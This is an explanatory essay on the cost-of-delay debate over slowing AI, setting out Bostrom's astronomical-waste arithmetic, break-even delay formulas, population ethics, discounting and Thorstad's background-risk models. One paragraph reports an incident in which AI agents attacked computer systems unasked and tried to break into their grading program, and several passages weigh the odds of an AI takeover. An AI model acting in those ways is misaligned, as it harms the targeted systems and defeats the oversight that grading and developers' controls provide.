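# Deferred or forfeited benefits: the safety reply to warnings that slowing AI costs lives

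## The warning about delay and the reply to it

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence that outperforms people at almost all intellectual work, and many researchers, including some at those companies, want the means to slow that work down. One objection to slowing it, the cost-of-delay warning, is that if more capable AI would bring cures sooner, some people who are ill today will die waiting for treatments that would otherwise have arrived in time. People who worry about AI's dangers usually answer with the deferral reply, which is that delay only postpones the cures, while a catastrophe would mean that nobody ever gets them.

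In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) wrote that without superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. That is about 62 million a year. The daily figure is closer to an upper limit on the lives lost to a day's delay than to an estimate of them, since some of those deaths would happen however good the medicine. But even a small share of it is a great many people. Bostrom also reversed the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He wrote that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

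Yudkowsky and Soares want a global ban on advanced AI, but in an online supplement to their book, *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, they say it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. They call "now or never" a "false dichotomy" because people can take the time to do the job properly and have the benefits afterwards. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), the AI researcher Katja Grace applied the same idea to regulation. She argued that the stakes of regulating AI too much are minuscule compared with the stakes of regulating it too little, and that a botched rule usually causes some unintended slowing, which is a low-stakes error.

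### The reply in four premises

The reply rests on four separate claims, and a person can accept some and reject others.

1. Benefits lost to delay arrive later. If AI would have produced a cure in 2031, a slower schedule produces the same cure in, say, 2036.
2. Catastrophe removes the benefits for good. Afterwards nobody is left to cure, or nobody is in a position to resume the research.
3. Delay lowers the chance of catastrophe.
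4. What counts is the total benefit, whoever receives it. A cure that saves a stranger in 2036 can make up for one that came too late for somebody else in 2033.

It follows that a delay can be worth the losses it causes. The four premises don't establish how long a delay or how large a loss would be justified, because none of them includes a number.

Premise 1 would be false if a delay never ended, a possibility covered in "Whether a delay would end". "The astronomical-waste calculation" covers the size of the permanent loss in premise 2, starting from a paper Bostrom published in 2003. Premise 3 needs a number for how much safety each year of waiting must add, which is the subject of "Models of how long people now alive should wait". Two sections cover premise 4. "The longtermist premises the calculation needs" covers the moral theory behind adding up benefits across everybody who might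 ever live, and "People who would die during the delay" covers the people who would bear the burden of acting on such a sum.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Premise 2 is true only of existential catastrophes. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defined an existential risk as one that could either end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or drastically and permanently ruin its chances of developing well. An existential catastrophe occurs when such a risk is realized. Most disasters, including terrible ones, are not existential catastrophes. A cyberattack that did hundreds of billions of dollars of damage would set medical research back, but the research would later resume. Its benefits would be delayed, as they would be if AI were slowed, so the contrast between deferring and forfeiting them would not apply.

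It can also be hard to tell which kind of disaster has happened. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves considers a worldwide totalitarian regime that AI has helped into power. Soon after the takeover, nobody could know for certain whether the regime would last, and so whether the loss was permanent. Extinction is clearly permanent, which may be why people who give the deferral reply mostly talk about it.

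Extinction is only one of Bostrom's four classes of existential risk. Another is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never comes near the technology it could have had. One way he imagines this happening is that a stable global regime blocks further technological change. A halt to AI that nobody ever lifted might qualify, so delay and existential catastrophe are not opposites by definition, and the safety reply depends on the delay being temporary.

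### Why people expect both cures and catastrophe

Both the warning and the reply assume that AI well beyond today's would be very powerful. In medicine, the reasoning is that research is intellectual work, so machines that do such work better and faster than people would speed it up. Bostrom expects superintelligence to lead to cures for all diseases and to therapies that restore youthful health, and gives the example of regrowing the neurons that an Alzheimer's patient has lost. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic and a biologist by training, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But Bostrom notes that many new treatments must also go through long clinical trials and then take more time to reach patients across the world, so he doubts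 that AI systems just short of the human level would cut death rates quickly.

AI's dangers come from the same abilities as its benefits. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), describes AI as capturing the power of cognition, which, like the human mind, can do great good and great ill. A system that can design a drug has much of the knowledge needed to design a pathogen, and one that can carry out a long research project unsupervised can also pursue an aim that nobody gave it. Amodei's main example is a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, and tried to break into the program that was grading them. The harm was small, but he worries about the same behaviour in a more capable swarm.

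Nobody knows how likely the worst outcome is, and guesses vary widely. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Soares, in remarks that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), described experts as split between those who put the chance of destroying civilization at 2–20% and those who put it above 90%. Amodei rejects the idea of a fixed probability and thinks developers and governments can make the risk very small through their choices.

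If he is right about that, the case for delay depends on what people do with the time. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, says that safe development needs progress in safety research, the ability to judge how large the risk is, and restraint in building more capable systems. His basic argument for restraint is that safety progress takes time, and developers who don't have enough time to make the next generation of AI safe will fail. Handing the safety research to AI systems helps, but it still matters how long those systems have to do it.

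The value of a slowdown depends on when it happens. Amodei thinks one made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak to show the behaviour that safety researchers need to study. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now believes that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), the forecasting group AI Futures Project gave a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover at full speed, and around 40% under a regime that held companies to a limit on risk. These figures are illustrative, and the group says it is highly uncertain, but they show how much someone who accepts premise 3 may expect delay to reduce the risk, and how much risk may remain.

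### Pause and pacing

"Delay" covers two proposals, a pause and pacing. A pause is a deliberate halt to the development or deployment of more capable AI. The 2023 pause letter asked for one of at least six months, according to the post *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* Pacing is a newer term, from a July 2026 statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary. Amodei uses pacing to mean that companies take long enough to make each model safe, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. He says it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In a remark included in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety,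 compared pausing to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine to the back of the car.

Pausing and slowing AI development overlap in practice. The AI Futures Project lists a temporary pause as the first and simplest of its four options for pacing. Still, people disagree about which to choose. In November 2026 Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" while arguing for a slower pace. A day later Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project answered, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), that the best course was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland thinks it will take many years to make the risk very small.

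Neither proposal has to take existing AI away from medical researchers. In the AI Futures Project's version, one way to enforce a pause is to make companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers with the models they already have. A laboratory could keep using those models to look for drugs. A delay holds back the cures that need models nobody has built yet, and an accurate count of its harm would include only those.

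### A cure in year 5 or year 10

A hypothetical case shows where the word "deferred" fits. Ten thousand people live on an island where a disease kills 100 of them every year. For simplicity, nothing else kills anyone and nobody is born. The islanders are building a machine that will find the cure. They can start it in year 5, with a 20% chance that it kills everybody at once, or spend five more years on its safety and start it in year 10, with a 10% chance that it does. If it doesn't kill them, it cures the disease the same day.

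| | Start in year 5 | Start in year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the island ever has the cure | 80% | 90% |
| Chance of a cure for a patient who would otherwise die in year 12 | 80% | 90% |
| Chance of a cure for a patient who would otherwise die in year 7 | 80% | 0% |
| Average number of survivors | 7,600 | 8,100 |

For the island as a whole, waiting delays the cure by five years but makes it more likely to come at all, which is the trade described in the deferral reply. The same is true for the patient who would die in year 12, but not for the one who would die in year 7. Waiting removes his risk of dying in year 5, so he is sure of two more years, but it takes away his 80% chance of living beyond year 7. When the cure comes in year 10, he will have been dead for three years. Under the reply, only a catastrophe forfeits the benefit, but for this patient delay forfeits it too.

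The islanders may still decide to wait. If they do, 500 patients die between year 5 and year 10, and each loses an 80% chance of a cure, an average loss of 400 lives. The other 9,000 people each become ten percentage points more likely to survive, which saves 900 lives on average. Waiting therefore saves a net 500 lives on average, counting only people who are already alive. But this result depends on how much the safety work reduces the danger. If five years of work brought it down only to 16%, an average of 7,560 people would survive after waiting, 40 fewer than if the islanders started early.

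The chance of disaster in year 5 matters just as much. If it is 95%, the year-7 patient gains two safe years by waiting and gives up only a 5% chance of a cure. Yudkowsky and Soares hold a position close to this. They grant that delay would cause deaths if it weren't for the fact that superintelligence "kills exactly the same people". Someone who believes this hardly needs premise 4, since almost nobody loses by the delay. At lower risks, the year-7 patient has a real complaint, and the answer to it has to come from ethics.

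### Whose welfare counts

On an impersonal view, the welfare of everyone who might ever live matters, including that of people who may never exist. Holtug (2004) writes in *Person-affecting moralities* that according to such views "welfare is good, period", and it makes no difference whether it comes from helping someone who already exists or from creating a new happy person. The best-known version is the total view, which the online textbook chapter *Population Ethics* defines as the view that one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total well-being. Premise 4 applies this idea to cures.

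On a person-affecting view, what matters is how an act affects particular people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* states the underlying intuition that an act can be wrong only if it makes things worse for some existing or future person. In the debate about AI, the term usually has a narrower sense, and Bostrom uses it for a perspective that considers only the interests of people who exist now.

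On the island the two views can give opposite answers. In the case where waiting lowers the danger only from 20% to 16%, starting early saves 40 more of the people now alive. Suppose that births resume once the disease is gone, and that 100,000 more people will live on the island over the following centuries if the machine does not kill everyone first. Waiting then adds an expected 4,000 future lives, which is four percent of 100,000. On a narrow person-affecting view the islanders should still start in year 5, but on the total view they should wait, because the 4,000 future lives far outweigh the 40.

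A real future could hold vastly more people than that. In their edited volume *Essays on Longtermism*, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) describe longtermism roughly as the view that making the far future go better is one of today's key moral priorities. An impersonal view does not by itself make someone a longtermist, because a person may care equally about people in every century and still doubt that anything done today has a predictable effect on those who live a thousand years from now. Longtermists think that some present choices do, and the choice of how fast to build AI is a leading candidate.

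## The astronomical-waste calculation

On the island, 100,000 future people were enough to make waiting the better choice on the total view. Bostrom (2003) made a similar calculation in *Astronomical Waste* for people who might one day live around other stars. The paper, published in the philosophy journal *Utilitas*, is about how soon humanity settles space, not about AI, but many versions of the deferral reply go back to its main result. It concludes that for a utilitarian (someone who judges acts by the total welfare they produce), even a small cut in existential risk is worth a very long delay.

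### Lives lost for each second of delay

Bostrom starts from the fact that stars give off energy nobody uses. An advanced civilization could use it to support people with good lives, but those people won't exist until that civilization spreads into space. He tried to estimate how many lives are lost for each century of delay, where a "lost" life is one that never begins, not a death.

He first mentions an estimate by Milan Cirkovic of at least 10⁴⁶ lives per century, a 1 followed by 46 zeros. Bostrom wanted a safer lower bound, because Cirkovic's figure assumes that a civilization could use everything that now goes to waste, and no known technology comes close to that. So he multiplied three rough quantities instead. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second.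 A human brain performs at most about 10¹⁷, so dividing by that number gives the number of simulated people the supercluster could support at one time:

10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

If 10³⁸ people could be alive at once and each lived for about a century, a century's delay would mean 10³⁸ fewer lives. Bostrom puts the loss at about 10²⁹ lives per second.

He repeated the calculation with biological humans for readers who doubt that simulated people are possible. He supposed that 10¹⁰ humans, a little more than Earth's present population, could live around an average star. The supercluster would then hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would forfeit more than 10¹³ (ten trillion) lives. He also assumed that these lives would be worth living. He considered this a modest assumption, since most people think that present lives usually are, and a civilization able to settle a supercluster could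 probably provide at least minimally good conditions.

At this point the argument seems to favour speed. If an invention or a little extra economic growth brought settlement forward by one second, ten trillion people would live who otherwise would not, and Bostrom remarks that few charitable causes could match that. Someone with a broader idea of welfare, which includes friendship, noble character or beauty, would reach the same conclusion, provided that they don't count one person's good for less because many others are also well off or because it comes later.

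The 170,000 daily deaths that opponents of slowing AI now cite come to about two a second. Bostrom's paper estimates a far larger loss from delay, and he still concluded that safety should come first.

### Why risk outweighs speed

Bostrom reached that conclusion by considering the chance that humanity never settles space. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people can realistically cause or prevent last for years or decades. Such a delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the time available, whereas an existential catastrophe would lose all of it. Bostrom inferred that even the slightest effect on the probability of settlement outweighs any effect on its date. For example, he wrote that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. He concluded that, for practical purposes, a utilitarian can replace the aim of maximizing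 expected welfare with the maxim "Minimize existential risk!"

The size of the population doesn't affect this result, because it cancels out. Suppose the supercluster stays usable for a billion years, or ten million centuries. With simulated people, the whole future contains 10⁴⁵ lives, and one percent of that is 10⁴³. Each century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives, so it takes 100,000 centuries, or 10 million years, to lose as many. With biological people, the whole future contains 10³⁰ lives, one percent is 10²⁸, and each century of delay loses 10²³, which again gives 100,000 centuries. A reader who thinks simulated minds are a fantasy can therefore still accept the 10 million years, but a reader who thinks humanity will be gone in a few thousand years can't, because the calculation assumes a future of a billion years.

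### A formula for the break-even delay

Bostrom gives no working for his figure. A simplified formula, supplied here and not taken from his paper, reproduces it:

**break-even delay ≈ cut in risk ÷ fraction of total value lost per year of delay**

The break-even delay is the longest delay worth accepting for a given cut in risk. If the future lasts a billion years and every year is equally valuable, each year of delay loses a billionth of the total value. Cutting risk by one percentage point is then worth a delay of up to 10 million years (0.01 divided by a billionth). Bostrom's "over" 10 million years is reasonable because galaxies last for several billion years, and each additional billion adds 10 million years to the break-even delay.

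The formula comes from comparing two expected values. Let *V* be the value of a future that starts on time, *p* the chance that humanity survives to have it, and *w* the fraction of *V* lost per year of delay. Going ahead now is worth *pV*. Waiting *D* years, and raising the chance of survival by *r*, is worth (*p* + *r*)(1 − *wD*)*V*. The two are equal when *D* = *r* ÷ [*w*(*p* + *r*)]. If survival is already likely, *p* + *r* is close to 1, so *D* is roughly *r* ÷ *w*. When survival is less likely, a gain of one percentage point justifies a longer delay. Raising the chance from 80% to 81% would be worth about 12.3 million years of delay, because it adds more than one percent to the expected value of the future.

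The yearly loss could be smaller than a billionth. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculated that about three more galaxies a year become too distant for even a light signal sent from Earth to reach, because the expansion of space is accelerating. That is thousands of stars a second, but about 20 billion galaxies are still within reach, and the volume of the reachable region shrinks by only about one part in 5 billion a year. Losing 1% of it would take 50 million years. The proportions are much the same for spacecraft travelling at anything from 2% to 100% of the speed of light. Ord concluded that a year's wait would be worthwhile if it improved humanity's chance of setting out by one part in 5 billion. He had already argued in *The Precipice* (2020) that the relative loss is what matters, even though the departing galaxies may seem to call for a "grand strategy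 of haste".

| Assumption about the future | Value lost per year of delay | Delay worth accepting for one percentage point | Cut in risk that justifies ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasts 1,000 years | 1 in 1,000 | 10 years | 1 in 100 |
| Lasts 1 million years, like a typical species | 1 in 1 million | 10,000 years | 1 in 100,000 |
| Lasts 1 billion years | 1 in 1 billion | 10 million years | 1 in 100 million |
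| Shrinks as Ord calculates | 1 in 5 billion | 50 million years | 1 in 500 million |

The top row shows how much the result depends on a long future. If humanity has only a thousand years left, losing a decade is serious, and a ten-year delay must reduce existential risk by a full percentage point to break even. The next section examines the calculation's premises, including whether anyone should count on a billion years.

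The formula also fails for delays that are long compared with the future itself. Ord estimates that waiting a billion years would put about 20% of the reachable galaxies out of range, and waiting 10 billion years about 80%. After roughly 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our local group would remain reachable. These figures assume that the expansion of space will keep accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts. But no proposal to slow AI involves a delay anywhere near long enough for this to matter.

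### Whether the end date moves

The formula treats the years of delay as permanently lost. But according to premise 1 of the deferral reply, the benefits are merely postponed. If they last as long as they would have without the delay, nothing is lost. Whether they do depends on what eventually ends humanity.

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord imagines advancing every kind of progress by one year. If something outside human control fixes the end date, such as an asteroid or the sun burning out, humanity skips a year at today's quality of life and gains a year at the final quality of life, which is presumably much higher. If humanity's own development causes the end, for example through nuclear war or using up resources, faster progress also brings the end forward. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, so that the listener reaches the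 best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

Ord points out in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, a chapter in the volume edited by Greaves and colleagues, that delay is the same thing in reverse. According to Ord, if humanity's end date is fixed, the value lost is the length of the delay multiplied by the difference between the value of a year at the end and the value of a year now. If the end date is postponed too, no value is lost, and humanity gains extra years at the present level.

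Suppose a year of human life on Earth is worth 1 unit now and will be worth 10 once a certain technology arrives in year 5. Humanity will end in year 1,000, so the whole future is worth 9,955 units. If the technology arrives five years late and the end date stays the same, people spend five more years at 1 and five fewer at 10, a loss of 45 units, or just under half a percent. The delay purely defers the benefits only if the end date also moves back five years, to year 1,005. In that case people still get 995 years at 10, and the total rises by 5 units.

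It is hard to be confident that the end date would move. Ord notes that if the final years are ten times as good as present ones, hurrying is worthwhile on average if the chance that the end date is fixed is more than 10%. At 10%, the delay in the example has a one-in-ten chance of losing 45 units and a nine-in-ten chance of gaining 5, which balance. Somebody who thinks humanity will probably destroy itself, but isn't sure, should therefore still expect a delay to lose value on average.

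The loss from delay stays small because it doesn't grow with the length of the future. If humanity lasted until year one million, the five-year delay would still lose 45 units, while extinction in year 5 would lose almost 10 million. This is why Ord thinks general progress can rarely compete with reducing existential risk. He finds that, for a species that would otherwise last a million years, gaining a year of progress is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in its chance of surviving the near future, which seems to him much easier to achieve.

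Bostrom's 2003 case differs slightly from both of Ord's. Ord describes it as a temporary advance, in which humanity reaches its full size in space sooner but the stars still burn out on schedule. A delay therefore shortens humanity's time at full size, whatever eventually ends that time. Bostrom argued that delay forfeits an enormous number of lives rather than merely postponing the benefits, but that this number is a tiny share of what a catastrophe would forfeit. People who say the benefits will still be there later are making a stronger claim than he did, and a stronger one than they need.

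Delay can also do permanent harm by prolonging humanity's exposure to some dangers. Some dangers come from taking a particular step, such as building a new weapon, and waiting only postpones them. Others, such as an asteroid that nobody can yet deflect, are present every year that humanity remains in its current condition, and a technology that would end them does less good the later it arrives. In a note, Ord relates these two kinds of danger to what Bostrom has called transition risk and state risk, respectively.

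Background risk of this sort can cancel a safety gain much faster than the burning of the stars does. From the fossil record, Ord puts the risk of extinction from natural causes below 1 in 1,000 per century, or 1 in 100,000 per year. If the risk were at that limit, and the delayed technology would have removed it, waiting would cancel a gain of one percentage point in about 1,000 years instead of 10 million. A five-year delay would add only 0.005 percentage points of risk. Ord thinks human-made dangers are larger than natural ones, so the risk added by delay could be higher. Bostrom's 10 million years applies to the net cut in risk, after subtracting any risk the delay adds.

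### Applying the result to AI

The 2003 paper calculates how much delay a given reduction in risk would justify. It doesn't estimate how much any particular delay would reduce risk, so it supports slowing AI only when combined with premise 3, that delay lowers the chance of catastrophe. Bostrom has not combined the two in his work on AI timing. He originally planned to include an analysis from the impersonal perspective in his 2026 paper on superintelligence, but set it aside for future work that he says "might never get done". The 2026 paper considers only people who already exist, and it finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. Bostrom had noted in 2003 that concern for existing people gives more weight to speed.

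For the kind of utilitarian described in "Astronomical Waste" (2003), premise 3 needs very little support. Assuming a future of a billion years, Amodei's one or two extra years would be worth having if they lowered the risk by two parts in a billion. The AI Futures Project's illustrative drop from a 75% chance of takeover to 40% would, by the simple formula, justify a delay of 350 million years, which nobody proposes. On these assumptions, the lost years barely limit how long to wait, and the delay should end when another year of safety work would remove less risk than another year of waiting adds.

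The same calculation counts against a delay that makes catastrophe more likely. If slowing the more careful companies let a reckless one overtake them, and this raised the overall risk by one in a million, the added risk would be as bad as losing a thousand years of a billion-year future. Someone who believes that moving fast is safer can therefore appeal to Bostrom's argument as legitimately as someone who supports a pause. Both would agree that the lost years themselves hardly matter, but disagree about whether waiting raises or lowers the risk.

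Like Carlsmith's argument for restraint, premise 3 also depends on what people do with the time. In Ord's model, all of civilization's progress moves together, so a delay would hold back safety research too, and people would reach the same dangerous step later, knowing no more than they would have without the delay. The risk falls only if some work continues while other work waits. Ord calls this differential progress and treats it as a separate kind of intervention, which needs its own justification. He allows that it might mean advancing moral and institutional progress while delaying some technology.

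## The longtermist premises the calculation needs

The calculation divides a cut in risk by the value lost per year of delay, and both numbers depend on views about ethics and the future. Bostrom's figure of 10 million years is based on the assumptions that people who may never exist count as much as anybody else, and that a benefit counts for no less because it comes later. It is also based on the assumptions that humanity will have a long and fairly safe future once it has dealt with AI, and that people should follow expected value even when the probabilities are tiny. Applying the figure to AI requires the further assumption that a takeover would destroy nearly everything of value. Rejecting one of these assumptions sometimes hardly changes the answer, and sometimes reduces it from millions of years to about one year.

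### People who may never exist

Nearly all the lives in the 2003 calculation belong to people who don't exist yet and may never exist. In the 1970s, the Canadian philosopher Jan Narveson objected to giving such lives any weight, arguing that we have moral reason to make people happy but not to create more happy people. On this view, a person who never exists doesn't miss anything, so nobody has grounds for complaint if the galaxy stays empty. Most people who find this attractive also think it would be wrong to have a child who was certain to live in agony. Philosophers call this combination of views the procreation asymmetry, because it treats a new person's misery as a reason against creating her but doesn't treat her happiness as a reason in favour.

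On this view, human extinction is bad mainly because it harms the people who die in it. Bostrom roughly estimated that if nobody alive in 2003 would live long enough to enjoy the resources of space, sudden extinction would take an average of about 40 years from each of six billion people. He thought this loss was comparable to world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but would no longer come before everything else.

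This shortens the break-even delay. If superintelligence ended all death as soon as it arrived, which is the most favourable assumption for speed, 62 million people would die for each year of delay, or about 0.76% of the roughly 8.2 billion now alive. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would then be worth a delay of about 16 months.

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that Narveson's view left out most of what is bad about extinction. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everybody. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because the surviving 1% could rebuild and their descendants might live for a very long time. Somebody who is neutral about adding new people can still regret the end of art, science and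 every unfinished project, but can't count the descendants' missing lives as a loss.

Parfit also described what he called the non-identity problem. Suppose a country adopts a policy of using up its natural resources, and the policy changes who meets whom and when they have children. Two centuries later, everybody alive owes their existence to the policy. They are poorer than the people who would otherwise have existed, but if their lives are worth living, the policy has not made any of them worse off. Most people still think the policy was wrong.

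The philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, make the same point about climate change. Almost all the expected damage will fall on people not yet born, and any serious climate policy changes who those people will be. Someone who gives no weight to effects on such people may have to say that their welfare creates no obligation to fight climate change, a position Greaves and MacAskill consider clearly incorrect.

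Non-identity cases support preferring a future in which people are better off to one in which different people are worse off, but they don't show that a future with people in it is better than one with nobody. A more direct argument against neutrality compares three outcomes: Ann never exists, she has a decent life, or she has an excellent one. If adding Ann leaves an outcome exactly as good, then the second and third outcomes are both equal to the first, and so equal to each other. But the third is plainly better than the second. Defenders of neutrality can answer that "neutral" doesn't mean "equally good", because nobody can rank outcomes that contain different people. Greaves and MacAskill find this implausible as a general rule, since nobody could then call a flourishing future better than a wretched one if the two had different inhabitants.

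The asymmetry, on which future misery counts against a future but future happiness counts for nothing, also implies that a trillion happy people and one miserable person are worse than no people at all, and that painless extinction would be an improvement. Few people who cite the asymmetry against longtermism want to accept these conclusions. In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson derives impossibility results for people who want to reject longtermism on moral grounds alone, regardless of how much they can in fact help the future. He finds that they must accept severe theoretical problems, which he suspects are worse than those of longtermism, and suggests that critics would do better to dispute the facts about how much we can help the future.

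Greaves and MacAskill also have a way to avoid the dispute. They grant that the value of adding happy lives is controversial but argue that longtermism doesn't depend on it, as Southan (2022) explains in *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'*. An AI takeover, unlike extinction, might leave the future populated. In the scenarios Greaves and MacAskill describe, a ruling AI settles the stars in pursuit of its goals, with a workforce that may consist almost entirely of other AIs. If those AIs are conscious, there will be a vast population whether or not the takeover happens, and safety work affects how well its members live. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper concludes that the case for longtermism therefore holds even on person-affecting views, which give extinction much less weight.

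This reply works only for some catastrophes. If AI kills everybody and the machines left behind feel nothing, there is no future population, and a follower of Narveson is again limited to the 16-month delay. If the machines can suffer and would have terrible lives, even he has reason to accept an extremely long delay to prevent it. He could accept one longer than 10 million years, because on his view the people who are never born during the delay lose nothing. But if the machines might have good lives, it is less clear what the far future loses from the takeover.

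### Benefits that come later

Pure time preference means counting a benefit for less merely because it comes later. Even a little of it has a drastic effect on the break-even delay. At 1% a year, next year's happiness counts for 99% of this year's, the year after for about 98%, and so on. The whole future, however long, adds up to no more than 100 years at today's value:

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + … = 100

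At a rate of 1% a year, starting the same future a year later shrinks the sum by 1%, so reducing risk by one percentage point is worth about one year of delay. At 0.1% a year it is worth about ten years, and at 3% about four months. The rate would have to be far below one part in a billion for the reduction to be worth anywhere near 10 million years.

Bostrom wrote that his first conclusion, that delay wastes an enormous amount of value, would hold under some degree of time-discounting. His later claim that reducing risk matters more than speed is much more sensitive to discounting, because it compares the next few years with the billion years that follow. Greaves and MacAskill call a zero rate of time-discounting "near-essential" to their own argument, and say that even a modest positive rate would defeat it.

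Greaves and MacAskill also say that almost all moral philosophers accept a zero rate. The usual reason is that pain or death doesn't seem any less bad for the person who undergoes it just because it happens later. At a rate of 1% a year, preventing one death today would be worth more than preventing 20,000 identical deaths in a thousand years' time. Economists disagree about the rate. In a survey of discounting specialists that Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38% agreed that it should be zero.

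Someone might instead give extra weight to people alive today, as parents do to their own children. This extra weight need not compound each year. If each person now alive counts a thousand times as much as a future person, the result barely changes when the future holds the 10³⁰ biological lives of the billion-year calculation. It changes a lot if humanity stays on Earth for a million years and only 10¹⁴ more people ever live, which is Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate. In that case, again assuming that AI would end all death, reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to about 17 years. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any plausible model of partiality discounts the future heavily enough to undermine longtermism, but in this smaller future a weight of a thousand would reduce the break-even delay to a length that people actually debate.

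Economists discount climate damage at rates of several per cent, which combine pure time preference with two other considerations. Future people may be richer, and so gain less from an extra dollar, or they may never exist because something wipes out humanity first. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad points out that uncertainty about survival can reduce the value of the far future even without any preference for the present.

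### Danger that continues after AI

Thorstad's argument is compatible with most of what longtermists believe about ethics, including counting all future people equally and following expected value. He argues that averting a catastrophe may still be worth surprisingly little if humanity will go on facing others.

His starting point is a simple model that he takes from Ord. Every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then

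*v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life, and at 0.1% it is worth nearly a thousand. If people can reduce the risk in the present century but not in later ones, cutting it by a fraction *f* is worth *fv*, where *v* is the value of one century. Even removing this century's risk altogether is therefore worth no more than one extra century, and halving it is worth the same whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. The first reduction is more likely to prevent a disaster, but the future it saves will probably be short.

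A cut of one percentage point is worth 0.01*v* ÷ *r*. That is five years' worth of human life if the risk *r* is 20% per century, and 500 years' worth if it is 0.2%. Thorstad draws the awkward conclusion that the people who think existential risk is highest, who are often the keenest to reduce it, have the least to gain from reducing it in a single century. The problem remains even if life is expected to improve. If each century's value grows with the square of the number of centuries elapsed, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 present centuries when the risk is 20% per century, but about five million when it is 0.02%.

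The same background risk shortens the break-even delay. Twenty per cent a century is slightly more than 0.2% a year. If a pandemic or a war has a 0.2% chance each year of ending humanity before AI arrives, each year of delay loses 0.2% of the expected future, and a one-percentage-point reduction in the risk from AI offsets about five years of delay.

Thorstad chose 20% as an example of a pessimistic view, but it includes the risk from AI, which the background risk should exclude. Ord put the total risk for the century at about one in six, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies human extinction, gives Ord's figure for AI as about one in ten. That leaves roughly 7% for everything else, and at that level a one-percentage-point cut in risk justifies a delay of about 14 years. Ord's numbers are one person's judgement, but anybody who puts the other dangers anywhere near that high can't also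 use the 10-million-year figure.

#### The time of perils

Longtermists usually reply that the danger won't last. *Charting the precipice*, a report by Rethink Priorities, a research group that compares charitable causes, describes the "time of perils" hypothesis, that risk is high now but will fall to very low levels if humanity gets through the present period. The astronomer Carl Sagan, who popularized the phrase, thought that technical civilizations might commonly go through such a period, and that some would learn to limit their powers while others would perish.

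Thorstad agrees that this could restore the value of reducing risk, but only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. His results for a cut in this century's risk from 20% to 18% show how much the value depends on both conditions. The values are in present centuries of human life.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
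|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

He compares humanity to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the risk lasts for a weekend, after which she can expect a long and happy life, she should spend a great deal to survive it. If it lasts all year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, and would do better to enjoy the time she has.

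Thorstad is unconvinced by three common arguments for the hypothesis that the danger will end soon. One is that humanity will become wiser. He answers that even perfect global unity would not increase countries' concern for survival enough. India and China each already hold more than 15% of the world's population, so a single world state would have less than seven times as much at stake as either has now. Even a twentyfold increase would be far smaller than the fall in risk that the hypothesis needs.

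Another reason is economic. Leopold Aschenbrenner has modelled a society that spends more on safety as it grows richer, because extra consumption matters less and it has more to lose. Thorstad objects that the worst dangers come from new technology more than from consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. The third reason is that people will settle other planets. This would protect them from asteroids and volcanoes, but Thorstad doubts that an AI able to take over the Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists".

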